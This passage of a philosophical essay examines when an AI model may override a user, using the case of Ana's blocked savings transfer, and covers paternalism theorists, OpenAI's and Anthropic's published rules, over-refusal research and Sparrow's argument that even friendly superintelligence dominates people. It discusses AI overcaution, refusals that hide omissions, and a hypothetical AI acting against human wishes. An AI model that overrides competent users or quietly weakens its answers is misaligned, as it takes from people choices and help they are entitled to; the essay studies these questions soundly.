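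Arneson's main example is Tom, the Pouting Young Adult. Tom has lost a job he wanted or a girlfriend, or someone else has adopted the rabbit he chose at an animal shelter. He wants to kill himself to express his disappointment. He is not ill, and he knows he would get over it. Feinberg's theory seems to forbid stopping him by force, and Arneson thinks a theory with this result is badly wrong.

Many readers will agree about Tom, but it doesn't follow that the assistant may block Ana's transfer. Tom would lose his whole life for almost nothing, whereas Ana would lose money, some of which she can earn again, for a kind of life she values. Arneson thinks coercion might be justified only when someone is egregiously wasting her life, and he doesn't claim that paternalism is generally a good policy. His argument shows that Ana's right could give way to a large enough benefit, but not that saving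 her £40,000 is large enough.

Arneson also argues from fairness. Some people are worse than others at making choices, through no fault of their own, and tend to have worse lives as a result. Paternalistic rules help these people most and would do very little for someone who always chose well. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off therefore has a reason to favour such rules, and Arneson describes opposition to paternalism as "an ideology of the good choosers".

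A law has to treat good and bad choosers alike, but a perfect assistant could leave the good choosers alone. Careful investors would then give up nothing to protect careless ones, so Arneson's argument is stronger for such an assistant than for laws. But each customer whose choice was blocked would learn that a machine had classed her as a bad chooser. Some of the people Arneson wants to help might prefer good advice to protection that lowers their legal or social standing.

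Even on Arneson's view, a perfect assistant could not keep overriding Ana indefinitely. He counts autonomy as a key part of a good life and says that a life spent under other people's orders would not be good for the person living it. Suppose Ana gains 5 points from each correct block but loses 1 point of autonomy from the first, 2 from the second, and so on, because each block leaves her with control over less of her life. The fifth block then brings her no net benefit, and the sixth does more harm than good, even though the assistant was right all six times.

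### Conly on people's own goals

Sarah Conly defends coercion more broadly in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She would ban cigarettes, for example, which Feinberg refused to do. A post on the Cambridge Blog, run by the book's publisher, summarizes her argument. Psychologists have found that human judgement is biased in predictable ways, although people usually think of bad choices as lapses they could avoid with more thought or self-control. People routinely overeat, smoke and get into debt. The post argues that if someone wants to be healthy and solvent, it is hard to see how letting her ruin her chances of either shows respect for her.

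That is a good reply to anyone who thinks respect always means not interfering. It is also an argument for weak paternalism, so it would support blocking the transfer if Ana were saving for a flat. In the fourth version, though, she wants to take the risk and accepts that she will regret it. Conly could answer that Ana, like almost everyone, wants to be solvent. But Ana can want something else more, and she hasn't made a mistake about means if she acts on the stronger desire.

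The blog post concludes that people need to help one another make decisions, even by coercion. This describes laws fairly well, because biased citizens make them for one another and have to obey them too. Help from an assistant would go only one way. Ana could not stop the assistant from making a bad investment, and it has no savings to lose.

### Raz on authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives an account of authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that seems to suit a perfect assistant very well. He argues that one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directives would help the second act on the reasons she already has better than judging for herself would. A patient who takes the dose her doctor prescribes will probably do better than if she worked it out alone. The directives have to serve reasons that apply to the person following them,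 so the bank's wish to keep Ana's deposit gives the assistant no authority over her.

Raz also thinks that a binding directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons, rather than adding one more reason to weigh. If Ana treated a perfect adviser's directives as one consideration among several, she would sometimes decide against them, and she would be wrong every time she did. If the adviser were only more reliable than she is, she would still do worse on average by deciding against it, unless she could tell which of its directives were wrong.

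Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. He states it as a separate condition of authority in a later essay, *The Problem of Authority* (2006). For example, a flawless matchmaker might find a woman a better husband than she would find on her own, but she still has reason to choose for herself, because having chosen each other is part of what makes a marriage valuable. Patients, by contrast, seldom gain anything by working out their own drug doses.

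Ana's transfer could be either kind of decision. If the money is for a flat, choosing an investment is a technical question, like choosing a dose. But if she is deciding whether to be a cautious person, the choice is more like choosing a husband, and her reply to the forecast suggests she sees it that way. On Raz's account, however, the exception applies only if deciding for herself really does matter more here than deciding correctly, and a perfect assistant might be a better judge of that than she is.

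Having authority over someone still does not by itself give permission to use force. Raz distinguishes authority from mere power, because an authority addresses people who can obey or disobey. If the assistant has authority over Ana, she ought to do as it tells her. But when it holds back her money, it is enforcing a directive rather than giving one, and it needs a further reason to do that, just as a doctor needs more than expertise to make a competent patient swallow a pill.

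### Shiffrin and Cholbi on replacing someone's judgement

Seana Shiffrin's *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) argues that paternalism is wrong because of its motive. A paternalist substitutes her judgement for someone else's, on a matter that is the other person's to control, because she thinks hers is better. Proving that the assistant's judgement is superior does not answer Shiffrin's objection, since she objects to overriding the user on those grounds.

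Shiffrin's account also explains why the same refusal can be paternalistic in one case and not in another. She was writing about the legal doctrine under which courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts. Critics call this paternalistic towards the people who signed. She replies that a court may simply be unwilling to help one party exploit another. A bank could likewise refuse to send money to a firm that preys on its investors because it doesn't want to take part in the firm's business. It would be acting paternalistically if it refused because it thought Ana was a poor judge of investments.

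Michael Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, builds on Shiffrin's view by dividing practical reasoning into three powers. A person has to recognise which options are worth considering at all, choose among them, and act effectively on her choice. Cholbi calls these powers recognition, discrimination and satisfaction. He imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants to stop her adult son from drinking, and who could interfere with any of them:

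- **Recognition.** She keeps him from ever learning that drinking has any appeal, by choosing restaurants without alcohol and keeping away friends who drink.
- **Discrimination.** She lets him consider drinking but exaggerates the dangers.
- **Satisfaction.** He has already decided not to drink, and she hides an invitation to the pub that might tempt him.

All three involve deception, so the differences between them should come mostly from the paternalism. Cholbi thinks interfering with recognition is the worst, because it determines which lives her son can consider and shows the deepest mistrust of him. Hiding the invitation is the least bad, because it serves a decision he has already made.

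This ranking is almost the reverse of how the steps would seem to Ana. If the assistant never showed her any risky investments, she wouldn't notice, whereas a block would make her furious. Yet on Cholbi's account, leaving out the options could interfere more seriously with her reasoning. He adds that coercion or deception can make an act worse overall than its rank suggests, so he isn't committed to preferring the block. But designers who judge interference only by customer complaints will probably miss the kind that troubles him most.

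Cholbi then considers the objection that if paternalism is wrong because it shows mistrust, it may not be wrong when the mistrust is accurate. This objection is strongest when the assistant is perfect. He answers that respecting people's reasoning includes respecting it when they use it badly, since any power of reasoning can go wrong. He draws on the philosopher Ian Carter, who argues that respect means declining to grade people's abilities once they are above a minimum. Cholbi compares this to a judge who must disregard hearsay even if it is true. Similarly, an assistant could have excellent evidence that Ana is a poor judge of investments and still be wrong to act on it.

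This rule might be easier for software to follow than for people. A mother who thinks her son is foolish can't easily ignore that opinion. Engineers could build an assistant that uses an estimate of Ana's judgement to decide how fully to explain things, but not to decide whether to carry out her orders. It would still check whether she falls below the minimum, below which Cholbi thinks the aim changes from respecting her reasoning to protecting or restoring it.

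Knowing the user well would not strengthen the assistant's case for overriding her. Many people think a husband who hides his wife's cigarettes does less wrong than a stranger who hides them, perhaps because he knows her better. Bengtson and Midtgaard argue in *Paternalism Is Not Less Wrong in Intimate Relationships* that his better knowledge does not justify treating the two cases differently.

Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit can outweigh the objection to paternalism, and that the benefit must be larger when the interference affects a more basic power. A perfect assistant's accuracy therefore still matters on his view, because it makes the benefit certain. He gives no way of calculating how much benefit is enough. Saving Tom's life would presumably be enough, but it is much less clear that saving Ana's £40,000 would be.

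### Estlund on experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund argues against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" *Estlund on Epistocracy* summarises his answer as being that reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, and that nobody has to submit to an expert whose status she can reasonably dispute.

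This reply is harder to defend if the assistant is perfect, because after thousands of correct forecasts its expertise about regret would be hard to dispute. But Ana could accept that it knows how she will feel and still reasonably dispute that it is an expert on how much her feelings next spring should matter, since correct predictions can't establish that kind of expertise.

Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, compares rule by the wise with interference in a single person's choices. He distinguishes two objections to paternalism. One is that the motive of improving a person's choices makes interference wrong. The more modest objection, which Estlund works with, is only that interference needs a permission, and that improving the choice often doesn't provide one. Stopping Ana from using her own money would be wrong if a stranger did it for no reason, and a perfect forecast does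 not automatically make it right.

Estlund concedes that the prohibition has a limit, which he calls the competence gap proviso. If a person's competence is low enough, and someone else could prevent serious mistakes by taking over, interference is sometimes permissible, most obviously with children. But he doubts that someone may interfere with a fairly competent person just because they are more competent, so there is probably a level of competence above which the proviso doesn't apply. For example, an economist who has won a Nobel prize has no right to take charge of her dentist's pension, however badly he invests it.

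### Whether adults would be like children to a very capable AI

If only the size of the gap mattered, a capable enough AI could treat every adult as a child, because it might be further ahead of Ana than she is ahead of a six-year-old. Estlund's threshold blocks that argument as long as adults stay above it. But the threshold might move. Some decisions require more competence than others, so a child can choose her own clothes but can't take out a mortgage. If AI systems made financial markets too complicated for any human to follow, Ana might fall below the threshold for investing without becoming any less able.

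Medicine is too complicated for most people to choose their own drugs safely, so most countries require prescriptions for many drugs. A prescription rule stops a competent patient from getting a drug without a doctor's approval, but it does not allow the doctor to make her take one. Similarly, Ana's limited understanding of the markets might justify some restrictions on what she could buy, but it would not justify letting an assistant invest her money against her will.

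Children also differ from adults in ways that have little to do with the size of the gap. Tamar Schapiro argues in *What Is a Child?* (1999) that a young child does not yet have a settled set of values from which to speak for herself. A mother who overrules her four-year-old is partly filling in for a will that has not yet formed. Ana has had a will of her own for years, and she still has it when an AI is cleverer than she is.

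Parents' power is also temporary, because if they do their job well, their child eventually no longer needs it. An assistant's advantage over Ana would more likely grow with each new model, so she would never outgrow any authority based on it.

A small child often can't use the information that would correct her mistake, which is why telling her about traffic doesn't replace holding her hand. Ana can usually use such information. If she couldn't follow the assistant's reasoning, she could still look at its record and decide how far to trust it, as most people do with surgeons and bridge engineers. Being able to choose whom to rely on is a kind of competence that doesn't require understanding engineering.

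Even a very capable AI would not be to most adults what adults are to children. Some people are not competent to make some decisions, but that depends on the person and the decision, not on how capable their adviser is.

### Parry on who controls a person's good

Suppose a brilliant gardener climbs over your fence while you are out and replants your flower beds. They look much better, but her skill gave her no right to touch your garden. *Why paternalism is wrong (when it is wrong)* (Jonathan Parry, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a person's welfare. According to the summary from LSE, his university, Parry holds that competent people have a right to control how others may use their good, much as they control the use of their bodies and property. On this view, someone who tries to benefit them without adequately consulting their will is trespassing.

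The assistant has consulted Ana, and she has said no. On Parry's proposal, she may then refuse the benefit even if the assistant's forecast is better than hers. A better forecast shows that the benefit is real, but it doesn't entitle the assistant to use that benefit to justify overriding her.

Blocking the transfer also interferes with Ana's property rights, but Parry's right is still needed. Property rights can give way when there is a good enough reason, and Parry's right concerns what can count as a reason. For example, a neighbour may break down your door to put out a fire while you are away. If the fire threatens the house next door, he may break in whatever you say. If it threatens only your house, and you have told him you would rather let it burn, he can't justify breaking in by pointing out how much he would be saving you.

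Van Oosterum describes two ways of excluding a person's good from consideration, using terms that go back to Raz. Enoch and the philosopher Daniel Groll exclude it as a motive, while Parry, in earlier work, excludes it as a justification. The difference matters for software because we can apply Parry's version without settling whether an assistant has motives. Under this version, if only Ana's own good could justify the block, her refusal rules out that justification.

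The analogy with property is weaker when nobody has asked the person's permission. People cheer up their friends and throw them surprise parties without asking, and few would call this trespassing. Parry's requirement of adequate consultation has to allow for such cases. Ana's case avoids this difficulty because she has refused. Tom's case is harder for Parry, because he is competent and has also refused. Anyone who would stop him for his own sake must either find that he isn't really competent or accept that his right to decide for himself has limits.

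### Domination by a benevolent machine

The theories so far concern what the assistant may do to Ana. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Robert Sparrow (2023) objects to the assistant having the power to do it. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another when it can interfere in her choices at will, without having to follow her interests as she judges them. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time.

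Sparrow applies this to a superintelligent AI, one that far exceeds human abilities in almost everything. He argues that even if researchers made such a system friendly, as many hope to, humans would be like the pets of a kind owner, free to run about only as long as the owner allowed it.

An AI that interfered only for people's benefit would still be interfering at will. As Sparrow points out, a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Asking people what they want and listening to the answer would not be enough. A government must give its citizens reasons, and they must be able to stop it if the reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Even a guarantee that it would never want to harm anyone would leave people dependent on what it wanted. They would be free only if it were unable to act against them, and Sparrow doubts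 that anyone could build such limits into it.

This objection does not depend on the assistant's accuracy, so it holds even if the forecast is perfect. It also holds if the assistant never blocks anything. If the assistant could have held back Ana's money at its own discretion, she was not free even on the night it sent the transfer.

Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that Sparrow's argument would also apply to a perfectly good God, who could interfere in human choices and whom nobody could overthrow or meet as an equal. If people should want nothing to dominate them, they should want God not to exist. Some people do, including the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God. But people who would welcome a good God and object to a good machine need to explain why they treat the two differently.

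Luck's own explanation is that people should not want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to destroy any alien civilisation that might become a rival. The attack goes ahead unless humanity's friendly AI can act against human interests and stop it. Luck thinks the future in which the AI stops the attack is clearly better. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something is still able to stop them for the right reasons. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent, because removing the parents' power would deprive the children of good care.

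Neither example supports giving an AI the power to stop Ana. The aliens are third parties, and even Mill would allow interference to protect them. Parents do act for their children's own good, but children differ from adults in the ways already described. Luck declines to argue that humans stand to an AI as children do to parents. He shows that some alternatives can be worse than domination, but says he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

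Sparrow's argument needs some adjustment for an assistant that Ana can delete. Her bank could already freeze her account before it had any AI, but it had to follow laws and answer to an ombudsman, and she could move her money elsewhere. Whether an assistant dominates her depends on whether she has similar protections against it. In the third version, she herself gave the assistant the power to block a transfer and could have decided how the block would end, so she largely controlled that power. She doesn't have that much control over a power the company gave itself in its terms of service. Her freedom to switch banks would also protect her much less if every bank used the same assistant.

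### Where the theories part

| | Could a large enough benefit to Ana justify the block? | What matters about her competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Arneson | Yes | How badly her choices are likely to turn out |
| Conly | Yes, if it serves her own goals | Which mistakes people predictably make |
| Raz | It could mean that she ought to obey, but force needs a further reason | Whether she would do better by following the assistant |
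| Shiffrin | Better judgement alone is no defence | The assistant's claim to be the better judge is the problem |
| Cholbi | Yes, but interfering with a more basic power takes more | Whether she is above a minimum |
| Estlund | Only if her competence is also low | Whether she is below a threshold and the assistant would do much better |
| Parry | No, if she is competent and refuses | Whether she is competent |
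| Sparrow | No, because the power itself makes her unfree | Little, since competent people can be dominated too |

One disagreement is whether autonomy is a good to weigh against others or a limit on what anyone may weigh. Raising the stakes in Ana's case, without changing anything else, shows which view someone holds. Arneson and Cholbi think the block becomes right once the stakes are high enough, though their thresholds might be very different. Parry thinks higher stakes only increase the value of something Ana is free to refuse. Tom's case makes it hard to hold that no benefit could ever be large enough to justify overriding someone. But someone can accept an exception for Tom's life without accepting one for £40,000, so the two sides may well agree about Ana.

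They also disagree about whether to measure Ana's competence against a threshold or against the assistant's competence. If it is measured against the assistant's, a company could release a better model in March and gain a right to overrule customers that it didn't have in February, even though the customers' competence and the stakes hadn't changed. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason to prefer a threshold. Under a threshold, a better model could give Ana more information, but the improvement wouldn't give it any more right to stop her.

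## What AI developers let their systems do

AI companies have had to decide what their assistants may do when a user seems to be making a mistake. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants the models behind ChatGPT to behave, and Anthropic's constitution (2026) does the same for Claude. Both are statements of intent, and OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. OpenAI has updated the October 2025 edition twice since, mainly to add rules about teenagers, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

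### The written rules and the four versions of Ana

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules at the top. Below them come OpenAI's adjustable rules, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. At the bottom are guidelines, which a user can set aside just by making her wishes clear. OpenAI puts as many rules as it can at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. But even a competent adult cannot switch off a protective rule at the root level.

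In the fourth version of the savings case, Ana is informed, competent and wants the gamble. OpenAI compares its assistant to a conscientious employee, who may politely object when a request goes against the user's best interests but respects the user's final decision. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview and to care about their long-term wellbeing. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only them, Anthropic says Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy. Under either text, the assistant would probably warn Ana and then send the money. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic lets the model judge how grave a danger must be to justify one. Arneson would approve of that weighing, but Parry would object to it once a competent person had refused.

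The Model Spec's closest rule to the case where Ana may not know about the regulator's warning is about slips. If a user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", the assistant should ask her to confirm what she meant before it does anything with serious consequences. OpenAI also wants the assistant to warn users of physical danger, for example by telling a user to be careful if her camera shows that she is working under unstable scaffolding. But if she reports a stranger outside her house, the assistant should not announce that it is calling the police for her, which OpenAI labels "overstepping". Mill's officer would approve of both rules, since a warning is enough in each case.

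Neither company lets its assistant do anything with Ana's money other than what she asked. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant and the user agree on a scope, which covers what the assistant may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. The assistant must keep to that scope even if going beyond it "seems to be in the user's best interest". It may only ask her to widen the scope. A better forecast therefore never gives the assistant more authority, and the same is true when Ana's competence is measured against a threshold. Anthropic likewise tells Claude not to do something other than what the user asked for, and to be open when it declines.

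In the third version, Ana asked a month ago to be stopped, and OpenAI's text has no explicit rule for people who want to bind themselves in this way. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, so tonight's order would cancel last month's request. Writing the block into the agreed scope would not help much, because the user can change the scope whenever she likes. But under another rule, a model should follow the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording, so it could treat Ana's first message as meant for tonight.

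### Signs of mania and unhealthy attachment

OpenAI is much stricter when a user may be ill. A root rule forbids its models from encouraging self-harm, delusions or mania. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply mentions the lack of sleep, suggests rest, and encourages the user to talk to a professional or someone they trust, but lists no flights. The reply OpenAI marks as a violation celebrates the user's energy and lists flights.

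In the approved reply, the model takes two nights without sleep and a grand mood as enough reason to hold back, without checking any of the four abilities that make up competence. A nurse coming off two night shifts might sound much the same, though holding back would do her little harm because she can find the flights herself in a minute. OpenAI also leaves the model to judge whether it may list the flights after voicing concern, since the bad reply in the example both lists them and cheers the user on. The model must also judge what to do if the user explains herself and asks again.

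In another example, someone who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. OpenAI wants the assistant to respond to the possible risk of suicide and not to name a shop. A short conversation could reveal an innocent purpose, and a mistaken refusal does very little harm compared with a death. Feinberg would still consider the rule hard paternalism when it is applied to an adult whose decision to die is informed and competent.

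One root rule, which applies even when nobody seems ill, forbids the assistant to enter into any relationship that undermines a user's ability or desire to have meaningful relationships with people. Suppose a healthy widower of eighty decides that he would rather talk to a chatbot than to his neighbours. He isn't ignorant or incompetent, but he cannot opt out of the rule. Anthropic instead asks whether the person would endorse their dependence on reflection. Someone who wants working code, for instance, may be happy never to learn programming, unless she has said that she wants to improve. This test is close to Enoch's hypothetical consent, and it could allow the widower his choice if his reasons were settled. But Claude has to work out what he would endorse, and may get it wrong.

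OpenAI lets its models assume that users care somewhat about truth, kindness and self-actualization. The models may use this assumption to interpret an unclear request, but never to override a clear one.

### Users who may be minors or in distress

The written rules describe what a model should say. OpenAI has also built systems outside its models to determine which version of ChatGPT a person gets.

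In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the hours when the person is active. Since August 2026, anyone the system places under 18, or who gives an age between 13 and 17, automatically goes into a separate version of ChatGPT with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Ortutay (2026) reported the launch for the Associated Press in *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*. In its principles for users under 18, OpenAI puts teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals.

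Age here stands in for competence. It is a crude substitute, since some 17-year-olds would easily pass a competence test and some adults would not, but people accept age limits for mortgages and alcohol. Estimating age is harder to defend because it will misclassify some adults, who must then prove their age by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. Under the Mental Capacity Act, by contrast, the burden of proof is on whoever doubts that an adult can make a decision.

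ChatGPT's alerts to other people started with parental controls in September 2025, a month after OpenAI was sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. If a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts and the system detects signs that the teenager might harm themselves, trained staff review the case and can contact the parent. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms, which it preferred to not alerting parents at all. For adults, the Model Spec says that staff may refer a case to the police when there is an imminent threat of serious physical harm. A referral that protects someone else is not paternalistic, and in August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

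The third measure, switching models during sensitive conversations, annoyed adults most. Early in September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some of these conversations to a model that reasons at length before answering. Later that month, people who had chosen the older model GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a system that switched models for individual messages when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics. In October, OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, now handled such messages just as well and would take over many of them. The company added that ChatGPT would still tell users which model was active if they asked.

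| Measure | Did OpenAI tell users? | Could they decline? | Could they appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Yes, publicly, and the account settings show whether the restrictions apply | No | Yes, with a selfie or identity document |
| Alerts to parents | Yes, when the accounts are linked | The teenager can refuse or end the link, but the parent learns if it ends | OpenAI described no way to contest an alert before it goes out |
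| Switching models | In a public announcement, but in the conversation only if they asked | No | No |

Switching the user to another model counts as an override, since it replaced the one she had chosen, but a mild one, because she still got an answer, possibly a better one. For someone in acute danger, getting a better answer within seconds could matter a great deal, and asking permission first might be absurd. But the system also reacted to ordinary emotional topics, and a competent adult grieving for her mother may have good reasons to prefer the model she knows. OpenAI could have added a line under the reply saying that another model wrote it, and a button to switch back, which would have made the switch closer to a changed default. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether, which disappointed some of the same people but didn't mislead anyone about which model they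 were using.

Anthropic took a milder approach to users in distress. In December 2025 it described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide or self-harm in conversations on Claude's website and shows a banner with sources of human help. Users can ignore the banner and continue the conversation. But Anthropic requires its users to be adults and closes the accounts of those it finds to be minors.

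### Whether declining to help is paternalism

The two companies mostly allow their models to refuse requests. If the model won't look up the flight to Iceland, the user can still fly there. Dworkin's definition covers omissions, such as a doctor's silence about a diagnosis, but that doctor withholds something the patient has a right to know. An omission that takes nothing from the user would not interfere with her liberty or autonomy.

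Suppose a taxi driver refuses to take a man to a casino because he thinks the man gambles too much. Several other taxis are waiting, so the man loses a minute. The driver has withheld his own help, but the man still has every option he would have had if the driver had stayed at home.

Shiffrin would still call the driver's refusal paternalistic, because on her view the motive is enough. In one of her examples, someone won't help a friend put up shelves because she thinks he relies on others too much for his own good. Her account explains why the man might feel insulted, and he could fairly complain about the driver's attitude. But that complaint doesn't show that the driver has interfered with his liberty. If paternalism requires interference, declining to help is not paternalism by itself.

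Declining to help can become paternalism in three ways. The first is when the user has a claim to the help. Ana's money belongs to her, and her bank has agreed to make payments when she orders them. If the bank's assistant declines to send the £40,000 and no other part of the bank will, the bank is withholding her property. She has a much weaker claim to a general chatbot's help in finding the firm's address.

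The second is that the user has nowhere else to go. If the man at the casino stop were on an island with one ferry, a ferryman who turned him away for his own good would be deciding where he could travel. Many cases fall between the ferry and the row of taxis. How much a refusal matters depends on the time, money and quality the user would lose by going elsewhere, compared with what is at stake for her. If Ana can make the transfer in the bank's app in two minutes, a refusal is a minor inconvenience, but it blocks the transfer if the bank has closed its branches and replaced the app with the assistant.

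The third is that the assistant hides the refusal. If it claims the payment system is down, Ana won't look for another way to pay. Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even when it doesn't say why, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It also forbids Claude from passing off a deliberately weakened answer as its best.

Users can currently take a request that one AI refuses to another AI. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) analysed data from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often than open-source models, whose makers publish them for others to run. Those refusals meant that weaker open-source models could compete for riskier requests. Kireyev and Vitorino estimate that imposing the same refusal policy on every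 model could concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

A user whom a leading model refuses can therefore usually find another that will help, with some loss of quality. That loss may be greater for most people than for visitors to LMArena, who are used to trying several models. The result also means that judging a refusal requires looking at more than one company. If five companies each decline to discuss a risky but legal diet, each has withheld only its own help, but together they may have removed the option. A law that imposed one policy on all of them would remove it deliberately, and would need the same justification as a ban.

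### How users react to refusals

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to evaluate 3,840 request-response pairs, in which the requests were potentially harmful and the responses refused in different ways. People reacted least negatively to partial compliance, which gives general information without details that someone could act on. It cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual motive made almost no difference to how people felt about the response.

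The nine models that Zheng and colleagues examined rarely offered partial compliance on their own. Six reward models, which score answers during training, also rated it lower than users did. Developers could therefore make refusals much less irritating without making models better at guessing why someone is asking.

Although partial compliance irritates users less than a flat refusal, it respects their choices better only if the assistant tells them it has left something out. Suppose a climber asks how to attempt a dangerous route alone. If the assistant flatly refuses, she knows to look elsewhere. If it gives her a pleasant page about mountain safety but omits the one passage she needed, she might think she has the whole answer. The ratings measure how people feel about an answer they have seen, so they cannot show whether anyone noticed what was missing.

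### Mills on guardrails

The philosopher Kevin Mills would object to withholding the passage at all. In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, Mills (2024) discusses guardrails, which are restrictions that developers build into a technology to stop people misusing it. He thinks there are excellent reasons for some guardrails and that developers sometimes have a duty to include them, but he argues that unlimited authority to impose them is incompatible with proper respect for users' freedom. He accepts them only for preventing accidental misuse and for preventing people from violating the rights of others, provided the restriction is proportionate. People will then use technology in ways that others disagree with, but he thinks liberty is worth that drawback.

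His first purpose, preventing accidents, is close to soft paternalism. Showing Ana the regulator's notice prevents an accident, and so does asking about a missing "not". If she has read the notice and still wants to invest, the transfer is no accident and the money is hers, so neither purpose would justify a guardrail. The rule about human relationships would fail in the widower's case for the same reason. Mania is a harder case because a manic person means to send the money. Her transfer is an accident only if "accident" includes choices she would not have made in her right mind. That broad reading protects her, but it also lets developers call any choice they dislike an accident.

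A developer could reply that it is also free to choose what it sells. Nobody thinks a knife maker wrongs his customers by selling only blunt knives, and by the same reasoning an AI company shouldn't have to sell a model that helps with dangerous climbs. Whether this reasoning holds depends on the same facts as the refusal question. A knife maker can sell what he likes when he is one among many, but Mills's concern about unlimited authority and Sparrow's concern about domination apply with more force to a few companies whose assistants stand between most people and their banks, doctors and employers.

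The company might also say that it doesn't want to take part in someone's ruin, like a bank that won't send money to a predatory firm. But when the only danger to the user is her own choice, the company can give this reason only if it rejects her judgment that the choice won't ruin her.

### Training models for users' long-term flourishing

Some researchers, including Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, want models to do more than warn and refuse. Companies train assistants by asking people which of two answers they prefer and adjusting the model to produce more answers like that one. The paper argues that this works well for computer code but badly for personal advice, because the answer someone likes in the moment may not be the one that helps them. It cites research which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their wellbeing doesn't improve.

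Anderson and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps asking whether someone is romantically interested in her. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep her from facing the truth, and no rating of a single answer would reveal the problem. The researchers want companies to offer at least one mode trained and tested for long-term results, such as less regret and steady progress towards the user's goals. Some of the training signal could come from features of single replies that psychologists associate with wellbeing, some from a model that predicts how a conversation will turn out, and some from asking users weeks later.

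Users would choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections in terms of the user's own stated goals, and the user could overrule it or leave coach mode at any time. Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that users choose the mode, are told the coach's reasons and can reverse their choice. They admit that this answer is incomplete because defaults and labels would still steer people, and they want outsiders to audit those too.

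*Positive Alignment*, which people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic helped to write, distinguishes two kinds of guidance by who sets the goals. In "consented guidance", users authorise a system to help them act in line with their deeper aims. In "technocratic imposition", someone else defines or enforces those aims. People should be able to choose either a system that simply follows instructions or one that helps them develop. The paper warns that a system with hidden values could push everyone towards a narrow idea of the good life while presenting this as kindness. It also proposes dividing oversight among many centres so that no single company decides what flourishing means.

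Choosing a coach is a better form of consent than accepting a clause in the terms of service, because the user chooses deliberately and can see what she has chosen. But someone who picks the coach to help her exercise has not obviously agreed to hear its views on her marriage. Being free to leave at any moment protects her from the coach, but it also lets her leave just when she most wanted to be challenged. Ana was trying to prevent this with her message last month. Neither answer settles whether a user should be able to choose a coach she cannot dismiss until morning.

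Training a model to reduce regret is also risky, because the model could do so by changing the user's opinions afterwards, as in the case of Ana's manufactured approval. The fourth version, where she knows she will be sorry and accepts it, raises another problem. A coach trained to reduce regret would treat her gamble as a failure unless its designers also gave weight to what she had said she wanted. Anderson and colleagues list users' agency as a separate training target, which would help, but the company would have to decide how much regret to accept in order to protect that agency.

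### One company's rule for millions of people

An overly cautious AI model can wrongly refuse far more people than a cautious bank clerk who misjudges unusual customers. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so a rule that wrongly refused one user in 10,000 each week would turn away about 80,000 people. They would tend to be the same kinds of people each week, because the model would repeat the same errors.

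Second opinions are harder to get when businesses use the same AI model. Suppose clerks at three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of customers with unusual plans, and their mistakes are independent. Such a customer who tries all three has a 0.1% chance of being refused every time. If the banks instead use one model that wrongly refuses the same 10% of these customers, her chance is 10%, and trying more banks that use the model doesn't lower it.

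Scale also has an advantage, since a company can correct a mistake for everyone at once, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. A company can also ask the public about its rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec. The company changed some rules where they disagreed. Such surveys are useful for rules about how a model should treat other people, but less so for choices that mainly affect the user. Even if 900 of 1,000 people think an assistant should talk Ana out of the gamble, the money is still hers, and *On Liberty* was largely an argument against letting majorities settle such choices.

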